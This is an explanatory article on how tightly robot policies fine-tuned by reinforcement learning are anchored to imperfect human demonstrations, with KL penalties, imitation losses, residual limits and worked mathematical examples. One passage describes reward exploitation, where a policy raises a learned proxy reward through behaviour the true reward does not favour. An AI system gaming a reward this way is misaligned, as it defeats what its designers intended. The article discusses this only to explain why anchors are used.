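# How tightly to anchor a robot policy to imperfect demonstrations

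## What does it mean to anchor a robot policy to demonstrations?

Many robots that handle objects learn in two stages. First, people steer the robot through a task by remote control, and engineers train a neural network to reproduce these demonstrations. Then the robot practises on its own and receives a reward when it succeeds, while a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network so that rewards come more often. During this practice, engineers usually anchor the network to the demonstrations with a penalty or limit that keeps its behaviour near what it copied. The people steering are often slow and clumsy, so an anchor that preserves a workable skill may also preserve its flaws.

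In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for a simulated five-fingered hand to copy 25 demonstrations per task. They then improved the policy with reinforcement learning, adding a loss that kept it close to the demonstrations. The same approach has since been applied to much larger networks. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a gradual shift in robotics from training policies from scratch with reinforcement learning to using it to adapt large pretrained policies.

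### A robot that plugs in a cable

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence had a robot push an Ethernet connector into a recessed port and a charger into a power strip. A connector catches on the housing if it arrives at a slightly wrong angle.

For each task, the team collected between one and ten hours of teleoperated (remote-controlled) demonstrations. They used these to fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. They then froze the VLA and trained a much smaller network to edit the motions it proposed. The robot practised for 400 to 1,000 episodes, and a human supervisor marked each one as a success or a failure when it ended. The anchor was a penalty that grew with the squared distance between the edited motion and the proposed one.

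Some vocabulary is needed to say this exactly. The state $s$ is what the robot perceives at one moment, here camera images and the position of its own joints or gripper. The action $a$ is the command it sends to its motors: 14 numbers, fifty times a second. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

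$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t , \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1 .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the plug task the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful episode, so faster insertions earn a higher return only because of the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for instance, the return is 0.37 for an insertion after 100 steps and 0.61 for one after 50 steps.

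The demonstrator is whoever or whatever produced the recorded behaviour. Usually that is a person, but it can be a program: Rajeswaran and colleagues found it hard to collect human demonstrations of turning a pen in the hand, because their virtual-reality rig gave no sense of touch, and used a separately trained controller instead. Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised training on those records. It adjusts the policy to minimise the BC loss,

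$$L_{BC}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored set of demonstrated states and actions. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. Nothing in the formula refers to success. The policy as it stands after cloning and before any reinforcement learning is the base policy.

### The anchored objective

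Practice without an anchor would simply maximise the expected return. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, write the anchored version by subtracting a penalty at every step. In general form it is

$$\tilde{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\Big( r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

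The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means an average over episodes in which the robot follows $\pi$. $D$ measures how far $\pi$ is from the reference policy $\pi_0$, which is usually a frozen copy of the base policy, and $\alpha \ge 0$ is the weight on that distance. At $\alpha = 0$, the objective includes only reward. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, the best available policy approaches $\pi_0$.

The usual choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

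$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and rises when $\pi$ favours actions that $\pi_0$ makes improbable. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and $\alpha$, the KL weight, is then a price in reward per nat. Suppose that a more direct motion would raise the plug robot's return from 0.37 to 0.61, at a discounted total of 4 nats over the episode. The objective favours the faster motion only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.06.

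For bell-shaped (Gaussian) action distributions the divergence has a simple form. If both policies have the same spread $\sigma$ and their average actions are $\mu$ and $\mu_0$, then along each dimension

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the reference policy aims the connector with a spread of 1 mm, moving the aim by 2 mm produces a KL divergence of 2 nats. With a spread of 0.5 mm, the same move produces 8 nats. Closeness in KL therefore depends on how narrow the reference distribution is as well as on how far the robot's hand moves, which confuses people when they reuse one robot's KL weight on another.

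By the same formula, the KL penalty and the squared-distance penalty in the plug example differ only by a constant factor for Gaussians of equal, fixed spread. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a related argument to turn a limit on KL into a limit on the distance between average actions.

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and papers differ on which direction they use. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is large when the new policy starts taking actions that the reference would almost never take, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is large when the new policy stops taking actions that the reference often takes. Two experiments with the same KL weight may therefore anchor the policy rather differently.

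### Four controls

The objective above describes a family of methods, and practitioners tighten or loosen the anchor with four controls. Papers tend to use $\beta$ for several of these controls, which is confusing.

The most literal form of anchoring is a KL penalty to a frozen reference policy. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) keep a frozen copy of the cloned VLA, run it on the observations the robot collects during practice, and penalise the divergence between its action probabilities and those of the policy in training. The penalty applies in every state the robot reaches, including states no demonstrator visited, where the frozen copy still outputs a distribution that may not be sensible.

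Engineers can instead add an imitation loss, $L_{BC}$, on the stored demonstrations. Training then minimises $L_{RL} + w\,L_{BC}$, where $L_{RL}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss and $w$ is the BC weight. Poyarkov and colleagues also test this variant, which needs no frozen copy. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a version called DAPG in 2017. A follow-up, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), explains that the added term pulls the policy towards the experts' actions in states the experts visited. In other states, the term affects the policy only indirectly, through the network's generalisation.

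A trust region limits how far the policy may move from the previous policy in one update, whereas a KL penalty to a frozen reference penalises distance from a policy that stays fixed. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) approximates a trust region by clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Because each update starts from the latest policy, small steps can add up. If an action's probability rises by 20% per update, it is about six times higher after ten updates. A trust region is therefore a much weaker tie to the demonstrations than the KL penalty, and either can be used without the other. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), on robot navigation, sets the KL weight to zero and relies on clipping and on freezing most of the network.

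A limit on edits, by contrast, never moves. In residual reinforcement learning the robot executes

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{res}},$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ comes from the frozen base policy, $a_{\text{res}}$ is a learned correction, and $\lambda$ scales it, in the notation of *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). If the correction network outputs numbers between −1 and 1, no amount of practice moves an action more than $\lambda$ from the base action in any dimension. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, chose this design for a humanoid robot partly because direct control over the size of the corrections makes exploration safer on real hardware.

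Finally, a schedule can change any of these over time. Reducing the anchor's weight during training is called annealing. Poyarkov and colleagues hold the weight constant for the first 100,000 steps, lower it linearly to zero over the next 200,000, and then train without an anchor. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) instead keeps the BC loss at full weight throughout and raises the weight on the reinforcement-learning loss from zero towards one, so the anchor becomes relatively weaker but never disappears.

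### Why not let the robot practise freely?

One reason to stay near the demonstrations is that a robot rarely succeeds by chance. The critical part of the plug task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 control steps, and the supervisor gives a single label at the end. The small network that Xu and colleagues train outputs ten time steps at once, 140 numbers in all. Varying those numbers at random will almost never seat a connector, and a robot that never succeeds gets no information about what success requires. Rajeswaran and colleagues described the same problem for a hand that must reach a ball, grasp it and carry it to a target before receiving any reward for completion. Anchoring the policy to the demonstrations keeps the robot in a region where some attempts succeed.

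The second reason for an anchor is that early practice can ruin a policy that worked. Many algorithms train a critic alongside the policy, a second network that estimates the return to expect from a given action in a given state, and shift the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. At the start of practice the critic may be freshly initialised, so its ratings mean nothing and following them can make the policy much worse. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) distinguishes "unlearning", an early drop from which the policy may recover, from "forgetting", after which recovery is nearly impossible. An anchor keeps the policy close to the demonstrations while the critic learns to rate actions more accurately.

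Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises the worry about a fresh critic but rejects it for its own method. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) challenges the conventional view that the critic should be pretrained. The strength of this argument for an anchor probably depends a good deal on the algorithm.

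The third reason is that the reward may be wrong. The true reward is the outcome that the designers want, such as a connector fully seated in the correct port. A proxy reward is the signal that training optimises. In the plug task the two are nearly the same because a person watches every attempt, but that labour is expensive, and robotics groups increasingly substitute a learned model that scores a video of the robot. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately by optimising such a score in simulation and reading task completion from the simulator's record of joints and contacts. Reward exploitation means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that the true reward does not favour.

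The argument for anchoring a robot policy first became prominent in work on language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard version, which is that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy. This assumes that the learned reward is roughly right near familiar behaviour and goes wrong further away. An anchor helps much less if the errors occur close to the reference policy.

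### Three levels of performance

Claims that a robot "surpassed its demonstrations" or "improved on imitation" often blur three quantities, which Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They write $J$ for expected return under the true reward. The demonstrator's expected return is $J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$, which they estimate by averaging the returns of the recorded episodes. The pretrained policy, here the base policy, has expected return $J(\pi_0)$, and the fine-tuned policy has expected return $J(\pi_N)$ after $N$ rounds of practice.

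The base policy need not match its demonstrator. Li and colleagues allow for pretrained policies that perform better than their data, about as well, or worse. This affects how to interpret a gain from fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned policy can beat a weak base policy by a wide margin and still perform worse than the operators who supplied the data.

Measuring the demonstrator's performance is also harder than it looks. Rajeswaran and colleagues, and later Ankile and colleagues, trained only on successful demonstrations, so their datasets have a success rate of 100% whatever the operator's real rate was. Speed is then a more informative measure. For the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues compare how fast the demonstrations, the base policy and the fine-tuned policy complete the insertion.

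Li and colleagues also split the best level reached during practice into parts:

$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = \underbrace{J^*}_{\text{prior}} + \underbrace{\big(\min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*\big)}_{\text{stability}\;\le\; 0} + \underbrace{\big(\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)\big)}_{\text{plasticity}\;\ge\; 0},$$

where $J^*$ is the higher of $J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$ and $J(\pi_0)$. This is bookkeeping, true by definition, but it shows where an anchor acts. Engineers add one to keep the stability term near zero, so that practice never drags the robot far below where it began. The same anchor may shrink the plasticity term, which contains all of the improvement.

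Rajeswaran and colleagues noted in 2017 that pure imitation cannot exceed the demonstrator's capabilities because it does not account for task performance. Reinforcement learning adds a reward signal for task performance, but an anchor partly overrides it. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) gave an early warning that a KL constraint to a suboptimal prior can severely restrict a policy from reaching optimal behaviour. For the plug robot, the central question is when the anchor keeps the fine-tuned policy near the level of its operators and the base policy, even though the reward signal would have supported something better.

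## What is wrong with robot demonstrations, and what does the cloned policy inherit?

An anchor holds the robot near its base policy, so the harm the anchor can do depends on what that policy copied. Demonstrations fall short in four ways. Operators make random errors, such as missed grasps. Different operators solve the same task differently. Nearly all operators share certain systematic faults, especially slowness. Some useful behaviour never appears in the recordings.

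### Noise and disagreement between operators

Random noise does the least damage to a policy that outputs a single action. When trained to minimise squared error, such a policy learns to output the average of the actions demonstrated in each state. If an operator's aim scatters around the port with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the average of 25 independent attempts is typically off by 0.4 mm. A policy that models the full distribution of actions instead reproduces the 2 mm scatter, including missed grasps.

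Averaging demonstrated actions fails badly when operators disagree. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average action drives straight into it. Engineers therefore often use mixture models or diffusion models, which can represent several distinct actions for one state and sample one of them. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study behind the robomimic benchmark, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the mixture with a single predicted action. On recordings of six operators performing a simulated two-armed task, this reduced the success rate by 58% in relative terms.

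A policy that models a mixture of good and bad demonstrations copies the bad ones too. In one diagnostic dataset, a single operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing a can in a bin and one tossing it outside. Policies cloned from this dataset, without regard to which demonstrations succeeded, completed the task in 64% to 70% of attempts.

Mandlekar and colleagues also grouped their operators by skill, two per group, and trained separate policies on each group's recordings. The table gives success rates in percent for placing a can and for the more precise task of fitting a square nut onto a rod. The policies "with memory" use a recurrent network to take earlier observations into account.

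| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, with memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 from experienced operators | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 inexperienced + 100 experienced | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Operator skill matters greatly on the nut task, and memory recovers only part of the loss. Adding recordings from inexperienced operators to those from experienced operators hurt the policy without memory but helped the one with memory. However, the policy with memory reached 84.0% on the nut task when trained on 200 recordings from one proficient operator, so the mixed data was still worse than the same amount of good data. Each group had only two people, so the exact gaps could easily differ with other operators.

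These results are from 2021, but operators still differed in *I3L* (2026), where three people with different amounts of experience supervised a robot hanging mugs and took over when it went wrong. Their interventions made up 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the recorded data in the first round, and the cumulative shares fell to 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7% by the third. These shares measure demonstration quality only indirectly, because they depend on how readily each operator steps in as well as on the policy.

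Some demonstrations appear to disagree only because the robot cannot perceive everything the operator can. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that an operator may act consistently on a cue that is missing from the policy's observations. Two different actions then appear to belong to the same state, and the policy learns a mixture of them instead of the operator's rule.

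Engineers can remove some bad demonstrations before cloning. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) lists several methods for this, including CUPID, which ranks demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy's performance. Filtering works only if the dataset contains better demonstrations to keep.

### Faults that all operators share

More demonstrations average out noise, but they don't correct a fault present in every one. Ankile and colleagues note that the performance of cloned policies tends to level off as demonstrations accumulate, and such shared faults may be one reason.

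Slowness is the best-documented flaw in robot demonstrations. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed that even data collectors with more than 100 hours of practice could not teleoperate a robot as fluently as they used their own hands. The researchers attribute this to obstructed views, the missing sense of touch, equipment delays and the difference in shape between human and robot arms.

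Cloned policies inherit this pace almost exactly. Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, ran ordinary diffusion policies on five simulated tasks and measured speeds between 0.97 and 1.08 times that of the demonstrations. Executing the same actions faster reduced success on the nut task from 83% to 55%. At higher speed, the robot's low-level controller lags further behind its targets, so the arm reaches positions that the demonstrations don't contain.

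SAIL reduces this problem by training the policy to predict the positions the robot actually reached, tracking them with a stiffer controller, and slowing down for delicate phases. It placed the can 3.2 times faster than the demonstrators with 92% success, compared with 97% for the policy at normal speed. On the nut task it kept success at 86% but ran only 1.18 times faster, so some of the operators' slowness was evidently appropriate to the task.

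Arachchige and colleagues compared SAIL with the naively accelerated policy on real robots, using ten trials per task, and SAIL succeeded more often on six of seven tasks. The exception was wiping a board, where SAIL succeeded seven times and the naively accelerated policy nine. That task also gave SAIL its largest real-world speed-up, 3.26 times. The comparison didn't include runs at normal speed, so it doesn't show how much the acceleration reduced reliability.

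DemoSpeedup shortens the demonstrations instead. Guo and colleagues first clone a policy from the demonstrations at normal speed and sample many actions from it at every recorded frame. They assume that the task needs precision where the sampled actions are similar and that the operator could be less careful where they vary, so they drop more frames where the actions vary. They then train a new policy on the shortened recordings.

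Across eleven simulated tasks, this raised the mean success rate of one common architecture from 70% to 74% and roughly halved the time per episode. (The paper prints 77% and 82%, which are the sums of the eleven rates divided by ten instead of eleven.) Because this corrects the fault before the base policy is trained, anchoring to that policy preserves the faster pace.

Pauses in the demonstrations can make a cloned policy stop permanently. If an operator stops for 40 control steps to look at the port and then moves on, the demonstration gives a policy without memory 41 examples of the same state, 40 with the action "stay" and one with the action "move". A policy that samples from the full distribution moves with probability 1/41 at each step, so it waits 40 steps on average, about as long as the operator did. A policy that always outputs the most probable action never moves again.

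The cloned policy can inherit repeated probing in a similar way. An operator who cannot feel contact may find the port by pressing, backing off and pressing again. A robot running the cloned policy would then do the same, even when its cameras show the port clearly.

The teleoperation device adds faults of its own. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that motions that are awkward to perform through the interface are recorded in a degraded form, which the policy may inherit. Its method lets the operator trigger a pre-programmed motion instead, and the policy learns when to trigger it. Policies trained on demonstrations collected this way performed better, although the paper concedes that an expert who knows the system can't easily give unbiased demonstrations without using it.

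### Missing behaviour and compounding errors

Some behaviours are hard for anyone to demonstrate well. *TypeTele* (2025), which presents a teleoperation system for dexterous hands, includes tasks that are difficult to complete with earlier systems. A dataset collected on those earlier systems would contain few good examples of these tasks.

When the task changes, a fault shared by the demonstrations can also leave the policy without a behaviour it needs. Guo and colleagues had a robot pick up a scanner, scan bags on a conveyor belt and put them in a basket. A diffusion policy cloned from normal-speed demonstrations succeeded in 28 of 30 trials. When they doubled the belt's speed, it succeeded in 7 of 30 because it had not learned a faster motion. The policy trained on accelerated demonstrations succeeded in 27.

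Demonstrations also often lack recoveries. Datasets that keep only successful episodes contain few examples of a robot dropping a connector and picking it up again. Small errors can then compound, because a slight deviation can take the robot to a state that no demonstrator visited, where the policy's next action is less reliable and can take it further away. If each step has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, the robot completes 100 steps without one 37% of the time and 250 steps 8% of the time.

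Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, restate a known bound on this loss for tasks with a finite number of states. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $n$ demonstrated episodes, the cloned policy's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the order of

$$\frac{H^2 S \log n}{n}.$$

The square appears because an error can occur at any of the $H$ steps and can forfeit the reward on all the steps that remain. For some tasks, no method that uses only demonstrations can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor. Policies that output several future actions at once reduce the problem because they make fewer separate decisions. Shorter demonstrations have a similar effect, which is one explanation Guo and colleagues offer for why acceleration sometimes raised success.

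### Posterior Behavioral Cloning

Cloning can also lose behaviour that the demonstrator does have. Let $n(s)$ be the number of times the recordings visit state $s$, and $n(s,a)$ the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ there. With finitely many states and actions, cloning sets the policy equal to the observed frequencies:

$$\pi_{BC}(a\mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}.$$

If the demonstrator takes a certain action 10% of the time in a state that appears five times in the data, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that the recordings miss the action altogether. A cloned policy that matches the data exactly then gives that action zero probability. A neural network rarely outputs an exact zero, but if the probability is very small, the robot is still unlikely to try the action in a few hundred practice attempts.

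Wagenmaker and colleagues say that a policy has demonstrator action coverage with parameter $c > 0$ if, for every state and action,

$$\pi(a\mid s) \ge c\,\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the demonstrator's policy. The robot then needs about $1/c$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to try a given action. Cloning guarantees no positive $c$. The paper proves that, for some tasks and small datasets, there is at least an even chance that no policy restricted to the cloned policy's actions can match the demonstrator. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that every small dataset has the problem.

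An obvious repair is to mix in random actions everywhere, but these do harm in states where the data already shows clearly what to do. Posterior Behavioral Cloning adds randomness only where the data is thin. It starts from the assumption that all demonstrator policies are equally likely, updates on the recordings, and averages over the policies that remain plausible. With $A$ possible actions, the result in any visited state is

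$$\pi_{post}(a\mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}.$$

With four possible actions and five visits, an action missing from the data now gets probability 1/9. After 500 visits, an action that is still missing gets only 1/504. The final policy mixes a little of $\pi_{post}$ into $\pi_{BC}$. Its coverage parameter is roughly $1/(A+H)$ for the rarer actions, and the bound on its loss has the same order as before.

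Robot actions are continuous, so the practical version estimates uncertainty in a different way:

1. Resample the demonstrations with replacement to make many slightly different datasets.
2. Train one simple action predictor on each, and measure how much the predictors disagree in each demonstrated state.
3. Train a diffusion policy on the original demonstrations, adding random noise to each action in proportion to that disagreement.

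For Gaussian actions with known variance $\sigma^2$ and a standard normal prior on their mean, the correct extra variance is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n)$, where $n$ is now the number of demonstrated actions in the state. With $\sigma = 1$, this variance is 0.5 after one demonstrated action and about 0.01 after a hundred.

Most of the experiments improve the policy by selection. The robot first runs the base policy many times, and a critic learns from the successes and failures. At each step, the robot then samples several actions from the base policy and executes the one the critic rates highest. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the two kinds of base policy had similar success rates before selection, 22.2% for ordinary cloning and 23.5% for the posterior version. Selection with a critic trained on 2,000 runs raised ordinary cloning to 36.3% and the posterior version to 63.4%. A policy with the same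 amount of noise in every state reached 47.6%.

The gains varied by task. On the nut task, the results were 54.4% and 56.8%, too close to distinguish given the error bars. On a real robot arm with ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot, selection raised the ordinary policy's successes from 3 to 5 out of 20 and the posterior policy's from 7 to 13.

Wagenmaker and colleagues then looked for the source of the benefit on a simple lifting task by varying which policy gathered the critic's training data and which supplied the actions it chose from. When the ordinary cloned policy did both, success was 68.1%, slightly below its 71.0% without selection. Success rose to 82.7% when the posterior policy supplied only the candidate actions, and dropped to 29.4% when it only gathered the data. Better candidate actions evidently mattered more than more varied training data.

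### Choosing among behaviours or adding new ones

Selection can also be combined with retraining. Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* on six simulated tasks, with base policies that succeeded 30% to 65% of the time. In each round, the robot executed the policy sample that the critic scored highest, and the team then retrained both policy and critic on all the episodes collected so far. This worked better than retraining the policy on successful episodes without a critic, an approach that soon stopped improving the policy. It also worked better with diffusion policies than with Gaussian ones, which represent a narrower range of behaviour. On a real-robot task, hanging a roll of tape on a hook, selection from a policy trained only on the original demonstrations did worst of the three methods compared. Dong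 and colleagues conclude that the initial policy must already have captured enough of the good actions.

A robot can still outperform its operators by selecting the better of their methods for each stage of a task. Suppose one operator grasps successfully 90% of the time and inserts successfully 60% of the time, and another has these rates reversed. Each completes the task 54% of the time. A policy that picks between their methods at random for each stage succeeds about 56% of the time, and one that always picks the better method succeeds 81% of the time.

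Selection can therefore remove missed grasps and clumsy strategies, as long as the base policy produces the better alternative often enough. It can also remove some pauses, since the policy in the earlier example already assigns some probability to "move". The rarer the better action is under the base policy, the larger the KL penalty for making it routine.

Selection cannot produce a faster motion if every operator moved slowly, or a recovery that nobody recorded. Posterior Behavioral Cloning offers limited help, because it aims to cover what the demonstrator might plausibly do, and a consistently slow demonstrator leaves little uncertainty about speed to cover. An anchor to the base policy discourages the actions needed to remove these faults, because the base policy gives those actions almost no probability. The plug robot needed such actions to insert connectors faster than its operators,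 which it eventually did.

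## How much improvement does a given closeness limit allow?

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the base policy. In simple cases, one can calculate exactly the highest reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence. No algorithm can exceed this limit, however long it trains. The calculation also explains why an anchored robot policy loses some of its demonstrators' faults but keeps others almost intact.

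### The reweighted base policy

Consider a robot that makes a single decision. It picks a motion $y$, earns the reward $r(y)$, and stops. With KL weight $\alpha$ and the base policy $\pi_0$ as the reference, the anchored objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(y)/\alpha}\big].$$

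The optimal policy's probability for each motion is the base probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the motion's reward, divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If the base policy is equally likely to make two motions and one earns 0.2 more reward, then at $\alpha = 0.1$ the optimal policy makes the better motion $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the other.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ and rearranging shows that, for any policy $\pi$,

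$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The term $\alpha \log Z$ is the same for every policy and a KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Dymetman traces the formula to control-theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

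An engineer can also fix a limit on the KL divergence and maximise reward within it. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the solution has the same form, with $\alpha$ set to the value that uses up the limit. Raising the limit therefore produces the same family of policies as lowering the weight.

### Improving a success rate

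Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that the base policy succeeds with probability $p_0$. Suppose also that every attempt starts from the same position and that the outcome depends only on the motion the robot chooses. The formula then multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\alpha}$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{1/\alpha}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

The KL divergence from the base policy is

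$$p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

Raising the success rate from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 36, from 0.25 to 9. This requires $\alpha = 1/\log 36 \approx 0.28$ and results in a KL divergence of about 1.15 nats from the base policy. Going from 0.1% to 90% multiplies the odds by about 9,000, which requires $\alpha \approx 0.11$ and results in a divergence of about 5.9 nats. The table compares the two base policies at the same weights.

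| KL weight $\alpha$ | Success, from 20% | KL (nats) | Success, from 0.1% | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.73% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | 96% | 6.4 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the stronger base policy more than triples its success rate, while the weaker one still fails more than 99% of the time. The weaker policy improves abruptly when $\alpha$ drops from 0.2 to 0.1. An engineer who tried only 0.5 and 0.2 on the weaker policy might conclude that reinforcement learning does not work on the task.

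Raising the success rate from $p_0$ to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p_0)$ from the base policy. That is 1.6 nats from 20%, 6.9 nats from 0.1% and 13.8 nats from one in a million. The required divergence grows slowly as $p_0$ falls, but it is infinite when $p_0 = 0$. Multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero, so a policy at a finite KL divergence from the base policy cannot produce a behaviour that the base policy never produces.

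Posterior Behavioral Cloning therefore adds variety to the base policy and also makes missing actions reachable within a finite closeness limit. In the earlier four-action example, it gave a missing action a probability of 1/9 instead of zero, so a policy that always takes that action is 2.2 nats from the base policy instead of infinitely far.

Two robots with the same average success rate may improve by different amounts under the same KL limit. Suppose one robot succeeds 20% of the time from every starting position. With a KL limit of 1.15 nats, it can reach 90%. Another robot always succeeds from a fifth of the starting positions and never from the rest, so it also averages 20%. It has no successful motions to reweight in the positions where it fails, so no finite KL limit lets it exceed 20%. Measuring success rates separately for each starting position would reveal the difference.

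### Chance events and the soft value function

A robot makes hundreds of decisions in an episode. The obvious extension is to treat the whole episode as one choice and multiply the probability of each trajectory $\tau$ by $e^{R(\tau)/\alpha}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its return. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that this is exact when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the state and action determine the next state. The robot's actions then determine the trajectory, so some policy can reproduce the reweighted probabilities.

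When the dynamics are random, the same formula also makes lucky events more probable, which no policy can do. Suppose the base policy inserts a plug slowly half the time, which always returns 0.6. The other half of the time it shoves the plug, which returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on how the cable lies inside the housing. Shoving returns 0.5 on average, so slow insertion is better, and the base policy's expected return is 0.55.

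At $\alpha = 0.1$, reweighting whole trajectories puts 96% of the probability on shoving, nearly all of it on shoves that happen to work. The expected return of this imaginary distribution is 0.99, but a robot that actually shoves 96% of the time gets 0.50, less than before training. Levine describes such a policy as assuming some control over the dynamics. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) derives the same risk-seeking behaviour as a limiting case of a broader family of control problems.

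The correction is to hold the dynamics fixed and reweight only the actions, one step at a time. With a discount factor $\gamma$, this leads to three equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big],$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the KL penalties on later steps. It averages over the next state $s'$ by probability, so lucky outcomes get no extra weight. The soft value function $V(s)$ approaches the average of $Q$ over the base policy's actions as $\alpha$ grows, and the highest $Q$ among those actions as $\alpha$ shrinks.

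For an episode of fixed length, one solves these equations backwards from the last step. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the resulting policy, which is the single-decision formula with $Q$ in place of the reward. In the plug example, $Q$ is 0.6 for the slow insertion and 0.5 for the shove. The optimal policy inserts slowly 73% of the time and has an expected return of 0.57.

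In this version, the anchor still excludes every action to which the reference policy gives zero probability, even when the KL weight is close to zero. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a paper on language models, observes that as the weight goes to zero, the equations reduce to ordinary planning over the remaining actions.

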